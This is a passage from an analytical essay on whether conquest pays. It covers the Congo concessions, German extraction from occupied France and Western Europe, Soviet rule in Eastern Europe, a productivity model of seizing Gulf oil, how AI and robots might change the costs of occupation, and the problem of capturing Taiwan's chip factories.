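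The chiefs may be part of the explanation. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the old Anversoise border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or to settle disputes. The companies had needed chiefs who answered to them rather than to the villagers, and some of the families the companies favoured may have kept their position.

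### Claims and costs

British investors mostly had to buy their stakes in the empire. Anyone with savings could buy shares in a colonial company, so when people expected large profits, they bid up the price and reduced their own returns. Leopold faced no such competition because he decided who received a concession and kept most of the shares.

He could also shift the burden onto others more completely. Many British taxpayers could vote, but the empire cost them less than £1 a head, so they had little reason to campaign against it, while someone with most of his fortune in colonial shares had a strong reason to defend it. The Congolese had no vote, and they could not easily leave because the companies kept lists of villagers and punished chiefs when people who had moved away missed their quotas.

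Leopold gave up the Congo to Belgium in 1908. The settlement awarded him 50 million francs, in gratitude for his sacrifices, to spend on purposes connected with the Congo. The colony had to pay this sum in fifteen yearly instalments.

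## Occupied industrial countries: Nazi rule in Western Europe and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe

Armed sentries could force Congolese villagers to gather wild rubber, but a steelworks also needs engineers, clerks, coal and reliable trains. Angell thought a conqueror could get very little out of an industrial country. By the late twentieth century many political scientists agreed, though for a different reason. They expected the people of a modern country to strike, sabotage machinery and work slowly until policing them cost more than the conqueror gained. Liberman called this the "quagmire" view and tried to refute it.

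He argued that rich industrial countries are worth more to an occupier than poor ones and are no harder to control. A peasant family can live for months on hidden grain, but a factory worker needs weekly wages, a ration card and coal from a mine that someone else runs. Whoever controls the payroll, the ration office and the railways can therefore threaten millions of people without posting a soldier at every door. Officials and managers are under the same pressure, and they can tell themselves that direct foreign rule would be worse. Anyone who resists risks prison or death, while everybody shares the benefits. An occupier who is ruthless enough can therefore make a whole society work for it fairly cheaply.

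Liberman studied the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi rule in Western Europe, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He compared what occupiers got from a conquered economy with what they could mobilise at home. If a government puts 60% of its own national income into a war and obtains 30% of a conquered country's, each unit of conquered income is worth half a unit of its own. Liberman's overall estimate was also one half, according to *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a critical review in Times Higher Education by the international relations professor Alex Danchev.

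### What France paid

France asked for an armistice in June 1940, about six weeks after the German attack began. Marshal Philippe Pétain's new government, based in Vichy, kept control of economic policy in most of the country, although its laws needed German approval in the occupied north and west. Germany demanded 20 million Reichsmarks a day to cover the cost of its troops. At the exchange rate Germany had fixed, this was 400 million francs a day, or 146 billion a year, over a third of French output.

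*How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares France's payments to Germany with French output in each year of the occupation, which covered only part of 1940 and 1944.

| Year | Paid to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French output | French output (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 82 | 19% | 419 |
| 1941 | 144 | 37% | 392 |
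| 1942 | 157 | 37% | 424 |
| 1943 | 274 | 55% | 493 |
| 1944 | 206 | 28% | 739 |

The shares are somewhat too high because the output figures miss much of the black market. White reports in *The Long Shadow of Vichy* that the black market may have been as large as 15–20% of output. Adding 20% to output in 1943 lowers that year's share from 55% to 46%.

After adjusting for inflation, White puts the total at 111% of what France produced in 1939, compared with 25% of a year's output for the indemnity of 1871. The total rises to 147% if it includes what German forces looted in 1940, about a third of which was military equipment.

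### Buying with other people's money

The invading troops brought special banknotes issued by German military credit offices. Nobody could spend these notes in Germany, so they could not push up German prices. INHA, the French national institute for art history, quotes a German explanation of how the offices could force a country's central bank to cooperate. The offices would keep supplying money until the bank agreed to provide its own, and if it refused, Germany would found a new bank. Belgium got a second bank of issue in 1940, after the governor of its central bank had left the country.

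The Banque de France redeemed the German notes and credited the daily charge to a German account. German officials spent the money on weapons, machinery and civilian goods, some bought on the black market. The French author Arnoult wrote in 1959 that the Germans had always paid correctly, but with money they had stolen from the French. Oosterlinck (2023) considers this simplified but thinks it sums up much of the problem.

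Germany made French goods even cheaper by setting the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least 50%. A machine priced at 3,000 francs therefore cost a German buyer 150 marks rather than 225 or more.

In ordinary trade, France sold goods to Germany on credit that Germany did not repay. Under a clearing agreement, German importers paid in marks, which stayed in a blocked account, and the French central bank paid the exporters in newly created francs. The marks were supposed to pay for imports from Germany, but France sold far more than it bought. By the end of 1943 Germany owed it nearly 119 billion francs. In the 1930s Romania's central bank had limited this kind of lending by refusing to buy marks from exporters until an importer needed them, but France paid its exporters at once.

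These sums were much larger than the cost of the occupation. At first the German authorities could not spend all the money, and in May 1941 they reduced the daily charge to 300 million francs in exchange for French investors' shares in Polish and Balkan companies. After the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, they spent the balance and raised the charge to 500 million. Scherner and White report in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on how Germany paid for the war, that a considerable part of the French money went to the war in the east.

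Over the whole occupation, Vichy covered 30% of its transfers to Germany with taxes, 36% by selling bonds and 34% by creating money. It tried to keep the new money from driving up prices. Rationing and price controls left people with francs they could not spend, so they deposited them in banks, which had to buy government bonds. The bonds paid about 3% a year, less than inflation, so French savers bore part of the cost.

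Letting prices rise might have reduced what the Germans could buy, at least until they demanded more francs. Vichy's ministers rejected this because they wanted to protect savers and keep the economy healthy enough for France to have a place in a German-run Europe. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that they also gave Germany far more money and manpower than the armistice required. In 1941 they expected Britain to surrender soon. Fewer than 40,000 Germans administered a country of about 40 million people.

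So Liberman was right that collaboration could let an occupier rule with very few resources of its own. But some of the collaboration Germany received depended on the French believing that Germany had already won the war, which a later occupier could not count on. The figure of 40,000 also leaves out the soldiers who guarded the coast against Britain. It is hard to decide whether to count them among the soldiers needed to hold France, because without the conquest Germany would have had to fight the French army.

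### Forced labour and falling output

Judging by tax receipts, France's official output had fallen by around two-fifths by 1943. Receipts stayed at 55–59 billion francs a year in 1938 prices, but rose from 14% of output before the war to 25% in 1943. The 55% of output that Germany took in 1943 was therefore only about a third of what France had produced before the war.

Some of this fall came from defeat, which had disrupted the economy, and from the war, which cut France off from most foreign suppliers. But the payments to Germany also made work less rewarding. Taxes rose and wages fell far behind prices. The official food ration dropped from 2,500 calories a day in 1939 to 1,200 at its lowest, and people who could not afford the black market went hungry.

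Germany also took workers from France, keeping around a million French prisoners of war and putting them to work. In February 1943 Vichy introduced compulsory labour service for young men, and over 600,000 French workers went to Germany during the occupation. Many others went into hiding, and some of them joined the armed resistance.

Moving French workers to factories in Germany left fewer in French factories that might have filled German orders. Fritz Sauckel, who was in charge of Germany's labour recruitment, wanted the workers in Germany, while its armaments minister, Albert Speer, preferred to leave them in France. In late 1943 Speer had French factories with German contracts exempted from the labour draft. By then half of the French workforce was employed in the German war effort.

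Occhino and colleagues calculated that the payments alone required French people to consume 16% less for twenty years, and that the labour draft and controls on wages and prices added substantially to this loss. They call their estimates lower bounds in the published version of the study, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008). If France could have borrowed abroad, as it did after 1871, interest on the loan would have taken only 2.6% of output a year. The French lost most of the difference without Germany gaining it.

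### Belgium, the Netherlands and the East

France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, according to estimates that Scherner and White take mainly from the historians Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov. Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Its economy was also advanced, so Scherner and White attribute the difference to politics. Germany had left the Danish government in office and treated the country fairly gently.

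German orders ended a long slump in Dutch industry, which boomed in the first years of the occupation. Danish companies also made good profits, which Danes preferred not to discuss after the war. Farmers were harder to control. Klemann and Kudryashov estimate that Dutch farmers produced 20–25% of their output in secret. This fits Liberman's mechanism, since people who grow food depend less on an occupier than people who buy it.

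Belgian industrialists faced the choice Liberman describes. Their country could not feed itself, and they remembered that in the First World War Germany had dismantled idle factories and deported workers. Alexandre Galopin, who ran Belgium's largest holding company, led a group of bankers and businessmen who decided to resume production but not to make weapons. This policy was difficult to maintain, because an army also needs coal, steel and cloth.

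Times Higher Education quotes Liberman's finding that West Europeans each contributed far more to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians, Russians, Yugoslavs or Greeks. He attributed this to Western Europe's more productive economies and greater willingness to collaborate. But Germany also treated occupied Western and Eastern Europe very differently. Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as inferior and planned to settle Germans on their land. In Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, German forces murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, and starved many more.

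About two million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity between June 1941 and early 1942, mostly from hunger, disease and shootings. Within months, Germany was so short of workers that its officials were rounding up civilians in Ukraine. Even in purely material terms, killing the prisoners wasted a huge amount of labour that Germany needed.

It is therefore unclear how much of the lower yield in the East was due to poverty and how much to violence. The Czech lands provide a little evidence, because most of their people were Slavs but they also had large engineering works. According to the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, a summary of Klemann and Kudryashov's book, Germany gave priority to war production there, as it did in Western Europe, and this kept the economy functioning. Industry seems to have given a country some protection from the worst economic destruction, though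 it did not protect Czech Jews.

Much of what Germany took from the East was labour. By August 1944 more than seven million foreigners, including prisoners of war, were working in Germany, and the largest group came from the Soviet Union. Klemann and Kudryashov put the value of foreign workers to Germany at about 10% of its war spending.

### Who gained in Germany

The historian Götz Aly argued in *Hitlers Volksstaat* (2005) that ordinary Germans gained. Soldiers used overvalued marks to buy food, clothes and soap in the occupied countries and posted them home. Their wives received generous allowances. Working-class families paid little extra tax, and many people bought the furniture of deported Jews at low prices. In Aly's view, the regime used plunder to buy its people's loyalty. He calculated that foreigners and persecuted groups provided most of the government's wartime revenue.

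The economic historian Adam Tooze objected that this calculation left out borrowing. Suppose a government collects 30 in taxes at home and 50 from conquered countries. Foreigners seem to be paying for 62% of the war, but if the government also borrows 100 from its own citizens, the foreign share is only 28%. Scherner and White report that foreign funds covered about a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, so Germans paid for most of the war.

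The regime's borrowing did not make Germans richer. They lost most of these savings after the defeat, when the currency reform of 1948 cancelled over nine-tenths of the value of bank deposits in the western zones. A defender of Aly could reply that a loan does not feel like a tax, and that the regime hoped to make conquered peoples repay it after victory. These points may explain why Germans stayed loyal.

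The two sides also use different comparisons. German families ate better than they would have if Germany had fought the same war without plunder, but they were worse off than they would have been in peacetime, because most of the takings went into the fighting. Countries under German occupation or influence supplied or paid for about a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and materials. A shell made in a French factory saved Germans the work of making it, but they needed the shell only because their government was at war.

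### Soviet removals and reparations

Soviet rule in Eastern Europe lasted about ten times as long as the German occupation of France, so it is better evidence of what happens after an occupier has taken everything that is easy to take.

The Soviet Union started by collecting reparations from its zone of Germany, which became East Germany in 1949. Soviet teams dismantled factories and railway tracks and shipped them east. Other factories stayed in place under Soviet ownership and delivered part of their output to the Soviet Union. Some of the dismantled machinery rusted beside the railway line, so the East Germans lost more than the Soviets gained.

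Brooks accepts Liberman's evidence that these transfers were substantial, but points out that the Soviet Union got very little from the other East European countries it occupied. It did buy Polish coal at a very low price until 1956. The Soviet Union gained most from the most industrialised of its new territories, as Liberman's argument predicts.

Soviet tanks put down an East German revolt in June 1953, and the Soviet Union then gave up the remaining reparations and returned nearly all the factories it had kept. By Liberman's standard the repression worked, since no uprising on that scale followed until 1989. But the Soviet Union now wanted East Germany to survive as a separate state, and East Germans could still escape to a richer West Germany. Taking more from East Germany would have encouraged more of them to leave.

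### Subsidies to the satellites

In the 1960s and 1970s the flow of resources reversed. The Soviet Union sold its allies oil, gas and raw materials in exchange for machinery and consumer goods that would have been hard to sell in the West. The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous argued in 1983 that this trade contained a large hidden subsidy. If the Soviet Union sold oil worth 100 on the world market for 70, then spent the 70 on machines worth only 50, it gave up 50 without any subsidy appearing in its budget.

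The subsidy grew when oil became expensive in the 1970s. From 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies based each year's prices on average world prices over the previous five years. If oil costs 10 for four years, jumps to 30 in the fifth and stays there, the allies pay only 14 in the sixth year.

Marrese and Vaňous thought that Soviet leaders accepted the loss in return for military and political support. Their critics disputed the size of the subsidy and this explanation. The estimate depended heavily on how much East European machinery was worth. Marrese and Vaňous inferred this from the low prices it fetched in the West, but Western trade barriers and poor marketing may also have lowered those prices. Franklyn Holzman, an American specialist on Soviet trade, suggested that the losses came largely from countries trading too much inside a closed bloc, as members of a customs union can do. In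 that case, the Soviet Union may have lost money without its allies gaining as much.

Soviet leaders worried about how much they were subsidizing their allies. A 1988 report that put the subsidy at $17 billion a year shocked the premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov. But the world oil price had collapsed in 1986, and because the allies paid a price based on a five-year average, they were by then paying more than the market price. Most of a subsidy that large would therefore have come from the Soviet Union overpaying for the allies' manufactured goods, which is the most uncertain part of such estimates.

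Brooks also cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which put the cost of the whole Soviet empire at up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64% of this cost, or about 1.9% of output.

Liberman did not think Eastern Europe was a burden overall. He pointed out that its governments spent more on their armies than they received in subsidies, and treated those armies as a contribution to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that these armies were worth much. The Soviet army had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so Soviet generals could hardly rely on Eastern European soldiers, and nuclear weapons already protected the Soviet Union from attack.

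An East German division made the Soviet Union richer only if it replaced a Soviet division that Moscow would otherwise have paid for. Some probably did. But Soviet domination of Eastern Europe was also one reason Western countries formed NATO, and without NATO the Soviet Union would have needed fewer divisions.

### Why the balance turned

An occupier can dismantle a factory only once, and after that it depends on what the country produces each year. In Eastern Europe, that output depended on the central planning the Soviet Union had imposed. The planned economies grew quickly while they moved peasants into heavy industry, then stagnated. Their factories wasted energy and made few goods that Westerners would buy, so these countries needed more Soviet oil and had less to offer for it.

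Holding the region also became more expensive. East Europeans rarely went on strike, which Liberman took as a sign that repression was effective and cheap. Brooks suggests that Soviet troops and subsidies may have kept them quiet, in which case both count as costs of holding the region. Liberman noted that the Soviet Union had needed large military interventions only three times, but Brooks thinks this could also mean that the troops were there to keep order. Nobody knows how many troops the Soviet Union would have stationed there if it had only needed to face NATO.

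The Soviet Union probably made some money from its empire in the first decade and lost money on it in the last two. Brooks considers the expense a main reason Soviet leaders gave up the empire in the late 1980s. A more cynical ruler might have cut the subsidies and used more force, but by then the satellites had borrowed heavily from Western banks and had little more to give.

### Occupiers who hold back

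Liberman found that occupation paid poorly in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and he blamed the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness both times. French and Belgian troops had entered the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect coal that Germany owed as reparations. Miners and railwaymen refused to work for them, and the German government paid their wages. In September, with its currency almost worthless, the government called off the resistance, and the mines started delivering coal again.

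Another explanation is that people in the Ruhr and Belgium could refuse to work without starving. The German government supported the Ruhr strikers with money from outside the occupied area. In Belgium, an American-led relief commission imported food throughout the First World War, and some of the aid went to the unemployed. No relief on that scale reached occupied France after 1940. The earlier occupiers were not especially gentle. France expelled over 100,000 people from the Ruhr and the Rhineland, and Germany deported Belgian workers until foreign protests helped stop the deportations.

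This reading keeps the part of Liberman's mechanism that concerns wages and food but gives less weight to brutality. It also avoids the circular argument that any occupier who fails must have been too soft.

Governments that answer to voters may still be unwilling to do what extraction requires. In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, Fearon (2008) reaches a similar result without assuming any resistance. In his model, the value of conquest depends on how the new rulers tax the territory. A dictator can set taxes there to suit himself. If a democracy gives the conquered people the same rights as its own citizens, they help to choose the taxes, so it gains little from ruling them. Angell's assumption that governments spend taxes where they raise them is a fair description of such a democracy, but not of Germany in 1940.

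Liberman's cases may also make occupation look easier than it usually is. He included only occupations in which the conqueror had enough control to try to extract something. Brooks objects that people who fight hard against an invasion would probably also be hard to exploit, and that their countries rarely appear in the sample because they are difficult to conquer. Germany, for example, might have profited far less from occupying Britain than it did from occupying France.

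### The cost of the war

Danchev thinks the profits Liberman found are misleading because they leave out the costs of war. Germany's own figures support him. Between 25 and 33 percent of its war spending came from abroad, and Germans had to pay the rest, even before counting the dead and the bombed cities. If Germany had stayed at peace, it would have avoided these costs, though it would also have received no tribute.

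Germany could not keep the profit from conquering France and avoid war with the Soviet Union. The French conquest arguably paid when considered alone, because the campaign was short and the occupation payments started almost immediately. But Britain refused to make peace, and its naval blockade left Germany short of raw materials, which gave Hitler an additional reason to invade the Soviet Union. The tribute helped to fund that invasion, which ruined Germany. White finds it hard to see how Germany could have supplied a war on two fronts without the resources of occupied Europe.

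The war also led Germany to take more than half of France's shrinking output, because Germany needed weapons within months. A government that expects to rule a province for fifty years has reason to keep its workers fed and its machines in repair.

Liberman thought that with a loyal and brutal German army and no Allied rescue, occupied Europe "might still be working for the Nazis today". French resistance alone would probably not have driven the Germans out. It is less certain that the Germans would still be making a profit. They would have had to take a smaller share to stop production from falling further, and the French would have had much less reason to cooperate once they realised the place in the new Europe they had been paying for did not exist.

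## Persian Gulf oil: what conquest would have earned

Germany needed French managers, clerks and railwaymen to get anything out of French factories. An oil field needs far fewer people, and a conqueror can hire foreigners to do most of the work. The wells can't be moved, and the oil sells for much the same price whoever owns it. Brooks's reasons for doubting that conquest pays, such as scattered supply chains and wealth that consists of knowledge, therefore hardly apply to oil. The countries around the Persian Gulf have roughly half the world's proven oil reserves, much of the oil is cheap to extract, and several of the owners are small states with weak armies.

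In *Crude Calculations* (2021), Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz asked why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract. They suggested that a very productive country gives up a lot of production at home when it sends people and equipment to war, and that this loss may exceed what the oil is worth.

### Two effects of productivity

Being productive helps a conqueror in one way and hurts it in another. Better weapons, training and transport let it do the same job with fewer soldiers. But each of those soldiers could have earned more at home, and the engineers who design its tanks could have designed something to sell. A short formula contains both effects:

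profit = R − A × y/m

- R is the yearly revenue from the conquered oil, after paying to extract it.
- A is the quantity of soldiers and equipment, or assets, that the conquest ties up when military productivity is 1.
- m is military productivity. If it doubles, half as many assets can do the same fighting and guarding, so the conqueror needs A/m of them.
- y is civilian productivity, meaning what each asset would earn in a year at home.

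Suppose the oil brings in 100 a year and A is 50.

| Civilian productivity (y) | Military productivity (m) | Assets needed | Opportunity cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 4 | 12.5 | 125 | −25 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 | 50 |

When civilian productivity is 10 and military productivity is 4, the country needs only a quarter of the original force. It would probably win easily, but it would still lose money, because each person it sends could have earned ten times as much at home as before. If both kinds of productivity reach 20, the profit returns to 50, but by then the country is so rich that 50 would add little to its wealth.

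With these numbers, conquest stops being profitable once civilian productivity is more than twice military productivity. A country can reach that point without noticing. If the two start out equal and civilian productivity grows by 3% a year while military productivity grows by 1%, civilian productivity will be twice as high after about 35 years.

The industries that make a state more able to conquer usually also make trade more attractive to it. Gartzke remarks that ancient Rome might have conquered all of Europe and Asia with modern weapons, but that it would have needed an industrial economy to make them, and that such an economy would have made trade more attractive than conquest.

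A lot therefore depends on whether civilian or military productivity has grown faster. Coe and Markowitz found that since at least 1950 most investment in innovation has aimed at civilian uses, and they infer that rising productivity should have made conquest less profitable. This evidence is indirect because it measures what people were trying to invent, and many civilian inventions turn out to be useful in war. For example, armies put computer chips in missiles, although the companies that made the chips smaller and cheaper were mostly thinking of office machines and telephones.

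The argument also assumes that the value of oil doesn't keep pace with the cost of seizing it. If a richer world wanted so much oil that R rose from 100 to 250, the country that lost 25 would make 125 instead. But over the long run, raw materials have tended to become cheaper while labour in rich countries has become more expensive.

### The United States and Iraq

Coe and Markowitz tested the argument on the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf. They considered two possible conquerors with very different levels of productivity, the United States and Iraq. They put bounds on the cost of conquest using two comparable wars, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Iraq's war with Iran, which began in 1980.

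In the estimates, higher productivity reduced the force a conqueror needed but raised the opportunity cost of that force by more, so it reduced the profit. Coe and Markowitz conclude that the difference is large enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's highly productive states. A poorer country like Iraq has less to lose by going to war for oil.

Neither war is a perfect guide to what seizing the Gulf would cost. American troops reached Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, then fought insurgents and militias for years. The invasion alone makes conquest look cheap, but the cost of the whole war may be too high an estimate, since an army that only wanted oil could guard the fields and terminals and leave most of the cities alone. But that would also give the inhabitants time to organise and rearm.

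Iraq fought Iran for eight years and gained no lasting territory. Iran had about three times as many people as Iraq, so the small Gulf monarchies should have been much easier to conquer. But Iraq's military budgets probably understate the cost of any war, because Iraq relied on conscripts, as France and Germany did before 1914.

R is the right measure for a country that could buy the oil instead, because owning Kuwait's wells would save the United States only the rent that now goes to Kuwait. Conquest would save little of what the United States spends on the navy that helps keep the Gulf open to tankers, because owning the wells wouldn't make the tankers safer. This holds even if part of that spending is counted as a cost of buying oil.

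### Kuwait in 1990

Iraq carried out a small version of the conquest in August 1990, when its troops overran Kuwait in about two days. The war with Iran had left Iraq deep in debt, partly to Kuwait, and with a large, mostly idle army, so it seemed to have little to lose by invading.

This would have been a bargain under the formula, but Iraq never got the revenue. Within a week of the invasion, the United Nations Security Council banned trade in Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out early the next year, and they set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left. Iraq then had to pay $52.4 billion in compensation out of its oil revenue, which it finished paying in 2022.

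Captured oil is therefore worth its price only if the conqueror can find buyers. Iraq also lost the trade it had before the invasion, a separate loss that R − A × y/m doesn't include. Other countries would find it harder to embargo the United States than Iraq, but they could still sell it less, lend it less or withdraw from alliances with it. The rulers of other oil states would also have good reason to look for another protector.

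It's also hard to tell from Kuwait whether productivity explains the rarity of conquest. If it does, Iraq was the sort of country that should have been tempted, and it did invade. But any poor country thinking of copying it now knows that much stronger countries might intervene. Those stronger countries could have taken the oil in 1991, when they had half a million troops in the area, but they handed Kuwait back to its ruler. High opportunity costs may be part of the reason, as may the wish to keep borders stable or the coalition's need for Saudi bases and Arab allies.

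Rulers can profit from a conquest that makes their country poorer if they collect much of the oil revenue and bear little of the opportunity cost. High productivity therefore deters a country from waging wars of plunder only if the people who decide on war bear a good part of that cost.

### States that live on land rents

Land rents are the income from owning land and what lies under it, minus the cost of farming or mining. Oil revenue is a modern example. A government that relies on land rents already knows how to collect them and can collect more by acquiring more land, while one that relies on taxing factories and offices would gain much less from a strip of desert.

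In *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (2019), Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon found that states less dependent on land were less likely to fight over territory. The pattern remained after they controlled for regime type, economic development, threats and geography.

It matters that they allowed for economic development, because an oil state can be rich without being productive in the formula's sense. Suppose a small country has a very high average income, nearly all of it from gas that a few thousand people produce. If the government drafts 10,000 clerks from overstaffed ministries, gas production doesn't fall. The relevant civilian productivity is what the drafted clerks would otherwise have produced, which may be close to nothing.

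States that live on trade and manufacturing aren't necessarily peaceful. The same study found that they were more likely to invest in the means to send forces far from home, and more likely to use them there. Its explanation is that such states care about access to distant markets. They want safe sea lanes and open ports and may well fight for them, but they don't need to own the countries they trade with.

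Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, use the same distinction to explain why conquest has become less common overall while some states still have strong economic reasons to attempt it. If they are right, a country's average wealth is a poor guide to the danger it poses to its neighbours, and its sources of income are a better guide. But part of the association may run the other way, because a government surrounded by enemies can find it hard to attract investors and be left with little income except from its land.

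### What AI would have to change

AI makes conquest cheaper only if it raises military productivity faster than civilian productivity. The country in the earlier example, with civilian productivity of 10 and military productivity of 4, loses 25 a year.

| Effect of AI | y | m | Opportunity cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples both | 30 | 12 | 125 | −25 |
| Triples civilian, multiplies military by six | 30 | 24 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
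| Multiplies civilian by six, triples military | 60 | 12 | 250 | −150 |

An AI boom that helped soldiers and civilians equally would not change the profit from conquest. AI might also change R by changing what there is to take, but this analysis sets that aside because the costs are complicated enough.

Civilian productivity may rise faster than military productivity. AI companies sell mostly to businesses, and software that writes code or answers customers is of little use in holding a foreign town. An army would need machines that can search houses and guard pipelines in the heat. But a robot that can patrol a refinery can probably also work in one, and an owner who sends it abroad gives up what it could earn at home. Inventing good robots therefore raises y along with m.

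On the other hand, some military tasks have no civilian equivalent. Software that picks out targets or coordinates thousands of small aircraft may raise m a great deal and y hardly at all. The opportunity cost of human soldiers could also fall. If AI took over most office jobs and nothing replaced them, a government could recruit former accountants cheaply. They might make poor soldiers, but occupation also requires drivers, guards and checkpoint staff.

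A also depends on the defender. If the country under attack can buy equally good machines, the attacker needs a larger force to beat it. Suppose AI triples civilian productivity and multiplies the attacker's military productivity by six. Those changes alone would turn the loss into a profit of 37.5. But if the defender's new weapons also multiply A by six, from 50 to 300, the opportunity cost becomes 375 and the attacker loses 275. The attacker therefore needs a lead over its target in military AI for as long as it wants to keep the oil.

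### Fighting and policing

A single figure for military productivity doesn't distinguish between winning a territory and holding it. Twentieth-century technology helped much more with winning. One aircraft could do the work of many guns, but soldiers still had to patrol the streets. As Gartzke puts it, "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." He thinks the labour cost of occupation helped end European colonialism. It became cheaper to let local dictators govern and to buy what they sold.

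Suppose 10 of the 50 assets go to winning and 40 to holding. Suppose also that civilian productivity is 10, and that military productivity is 20 in battle but 2 in policing. Winning then costs 5 a year and holding costs 200, so a conqueror who takes in 100 makes a net loss of 105. If ground robots raise productivity in policing to 20, holding costs 20 and the same conquest makes a profit of 75.

This is why Gartzke expects cheap automated ground systems to matter more than better aircraft. They could take over patrols and other routine work of an occupation, and governments might again find it worthwhile to seize territory, either to plunder its resources or to deny them to a rival. He notes that Israel already uses remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders. Policing a city with machines is much harder than patrolling a border, but oil fields would be among the easier places to occupy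 this way because they are fixed and contain few people.

### More wars, fewer settlements

Gartzke expects automated wars to be more frequent because a government that risks only machines has fewer deaths among its own soldiers to explain, so it needs less political support before it attacks. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, describes an emerging consensus among researchers that drones lead states to start more conflicts.

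He also expects these wars to be less decisive, based on a theory of why wars end. Fighting is wasteful, so two governments that agreed about how a war would turn out could settle on that result beforehand and avoid the losses. They fight partly because they disagree about who is stronger and who is willing to suffer more. They gradually find out by fighting, and at some point both prefer a settlement.

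Battles between machines show which side has the better machines, but much less about how far each side is prepared to go, because governments send machines to avoid losing what they value most. The loser can refuse to give in, build more robots and try again. Gartzke compares this with the bombing of Iraq in 1991, which destroyed a great deal of property but didn't persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, so ground troops had to remove his army.

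He concludes that a side that can't win by destroying machines will look for something the enemy would hate to lose, and attack civilians. When only one side has robots, the other has no soldiers to shoot at and has even more reason to attack the enemy's cities or allies. A country that automates its army because it can't bear casualties also reveals that weakness to its enemies. He recalls that the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid got the United States to withdraw from Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans.

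Some wars wouldn't happen, because a government that expects to lose may prefer to hand over part of its oil revenue. But a threat is less convincing if the government making it has shown only that it is willing to lose robots.

Gartzke's argument fits coercion better than it fits the seizure of oil. He makes the distinction himself with the example of a mugger, who needs the victim's consent if he demands a wallet but not if he knocks the victim out and takes it. Likewise, an army that can hold an oil field doesn't need the former owner to admit defeat, only to stop attacking, and machines may make him less likely to stop.

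Repeated attacks quickly reduce the profit. If winning a war costs 60 and prevents another for twenty years, the cost averages 3 a year. If the loser rebuilds its robot army and attacks every three years, the cost rises to 20 a year, even if it loses every time. Gartzke expects victors to respond by destroying or capturing the factories where the enemy makes its machines. That requires a larger war than one for a few oil fields, and it won't work if the enemy can import machines.

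No two all-machine armies have fought a war, so all this is conjecture. The war Russia launched against Ukraine in 2022 is a partial comparison. Both sides used huge numbers of drones and the front moved slowly for years, which sounds like what Gartzke predicted. But soldiers on both sides also died in very large numbers, so the war can't show how governments behave when they risk only equipment.

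Oil installations are also easy to damage from a distance. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit the processing plant at Abqaiq in Saudi Arabia and briefly halted about half of the country's oil production. The owner of an occupied oil field could make the conquest unprofitable without recapturing the field, by repeatedly hitting the pipelines and the export terminal until the occupier spent more on air defence than it earned from the oil.

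## Seizing Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims as its own. If China captured the factories undamaged, it might still be unable to run them, because a modern chip factory depends on repairs, materials and designs from several countries. Brooks described this problem in 1999, using the example of a car factory. An army that captures an oil field, by contrast, can hire foreigners to run it.

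### Why obedience isn't enough

Brooks accepts Liberman's finding that a ruthless occupier can suppress resistance. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had argued that an occupier must ban the computers and photocopiers a modern economy needs, because rebels use them too. Liberman replied that governments can use the same technology to watch people, and Brooks accepts this as well. But Brooks thinks conquest might bring in little even if everybody obeyed, and each of his four changes in production is a reason why.

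In an economy that depends on knowledge, an occupier can ship machines home, but they are much less useful without the people trained to run them. New products also need investors, who avoid a ruler who may confiscate their profits. The occupier can invest his own money, but then he has less for his own industries. He also has to supervise the workers, and it is much harder to tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem than whether a labourer is digging. Close supervision tends to lead to fewer new ideas, so the losses grow over time.

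Production had also spread across countries. A conqueror who captures a factory that makes car transmissions can't make whole cars unless he builds or converts other factories, or buys the remaining parts abroad. He could sell the transmissions instead, but the carmaker will look for another supplier because it has to worry about a counterattack on the factory, confiscation, disrupted shipping and sanctions. If the carmaker owned the factory before the war, it will stop sending new technology there, and the factory will soon be out of date.

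Firms increasingly developed new technology with foreign partners, as IBM, Siemens and Toshiba did with a new chip in 1992. A conqueror who captures one partner gets only part of the technology, and the others can replace the partner they lost. He may even bomb a company that his own country's firms rely on.

The fourth change, easier foreign investment, makes conquest less necessary. By 1989 a quarter of Canada's 500 largest companies were subsidiaries of American ones, so the United States had little to gain by annexing Canada.

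Brooks concluded that the gains from conquering an advanced country had fallen a lot, though not to zero. He admitted that he could not test this properly, because nobody had conquered such a country since the changes took place.

### What China would capture

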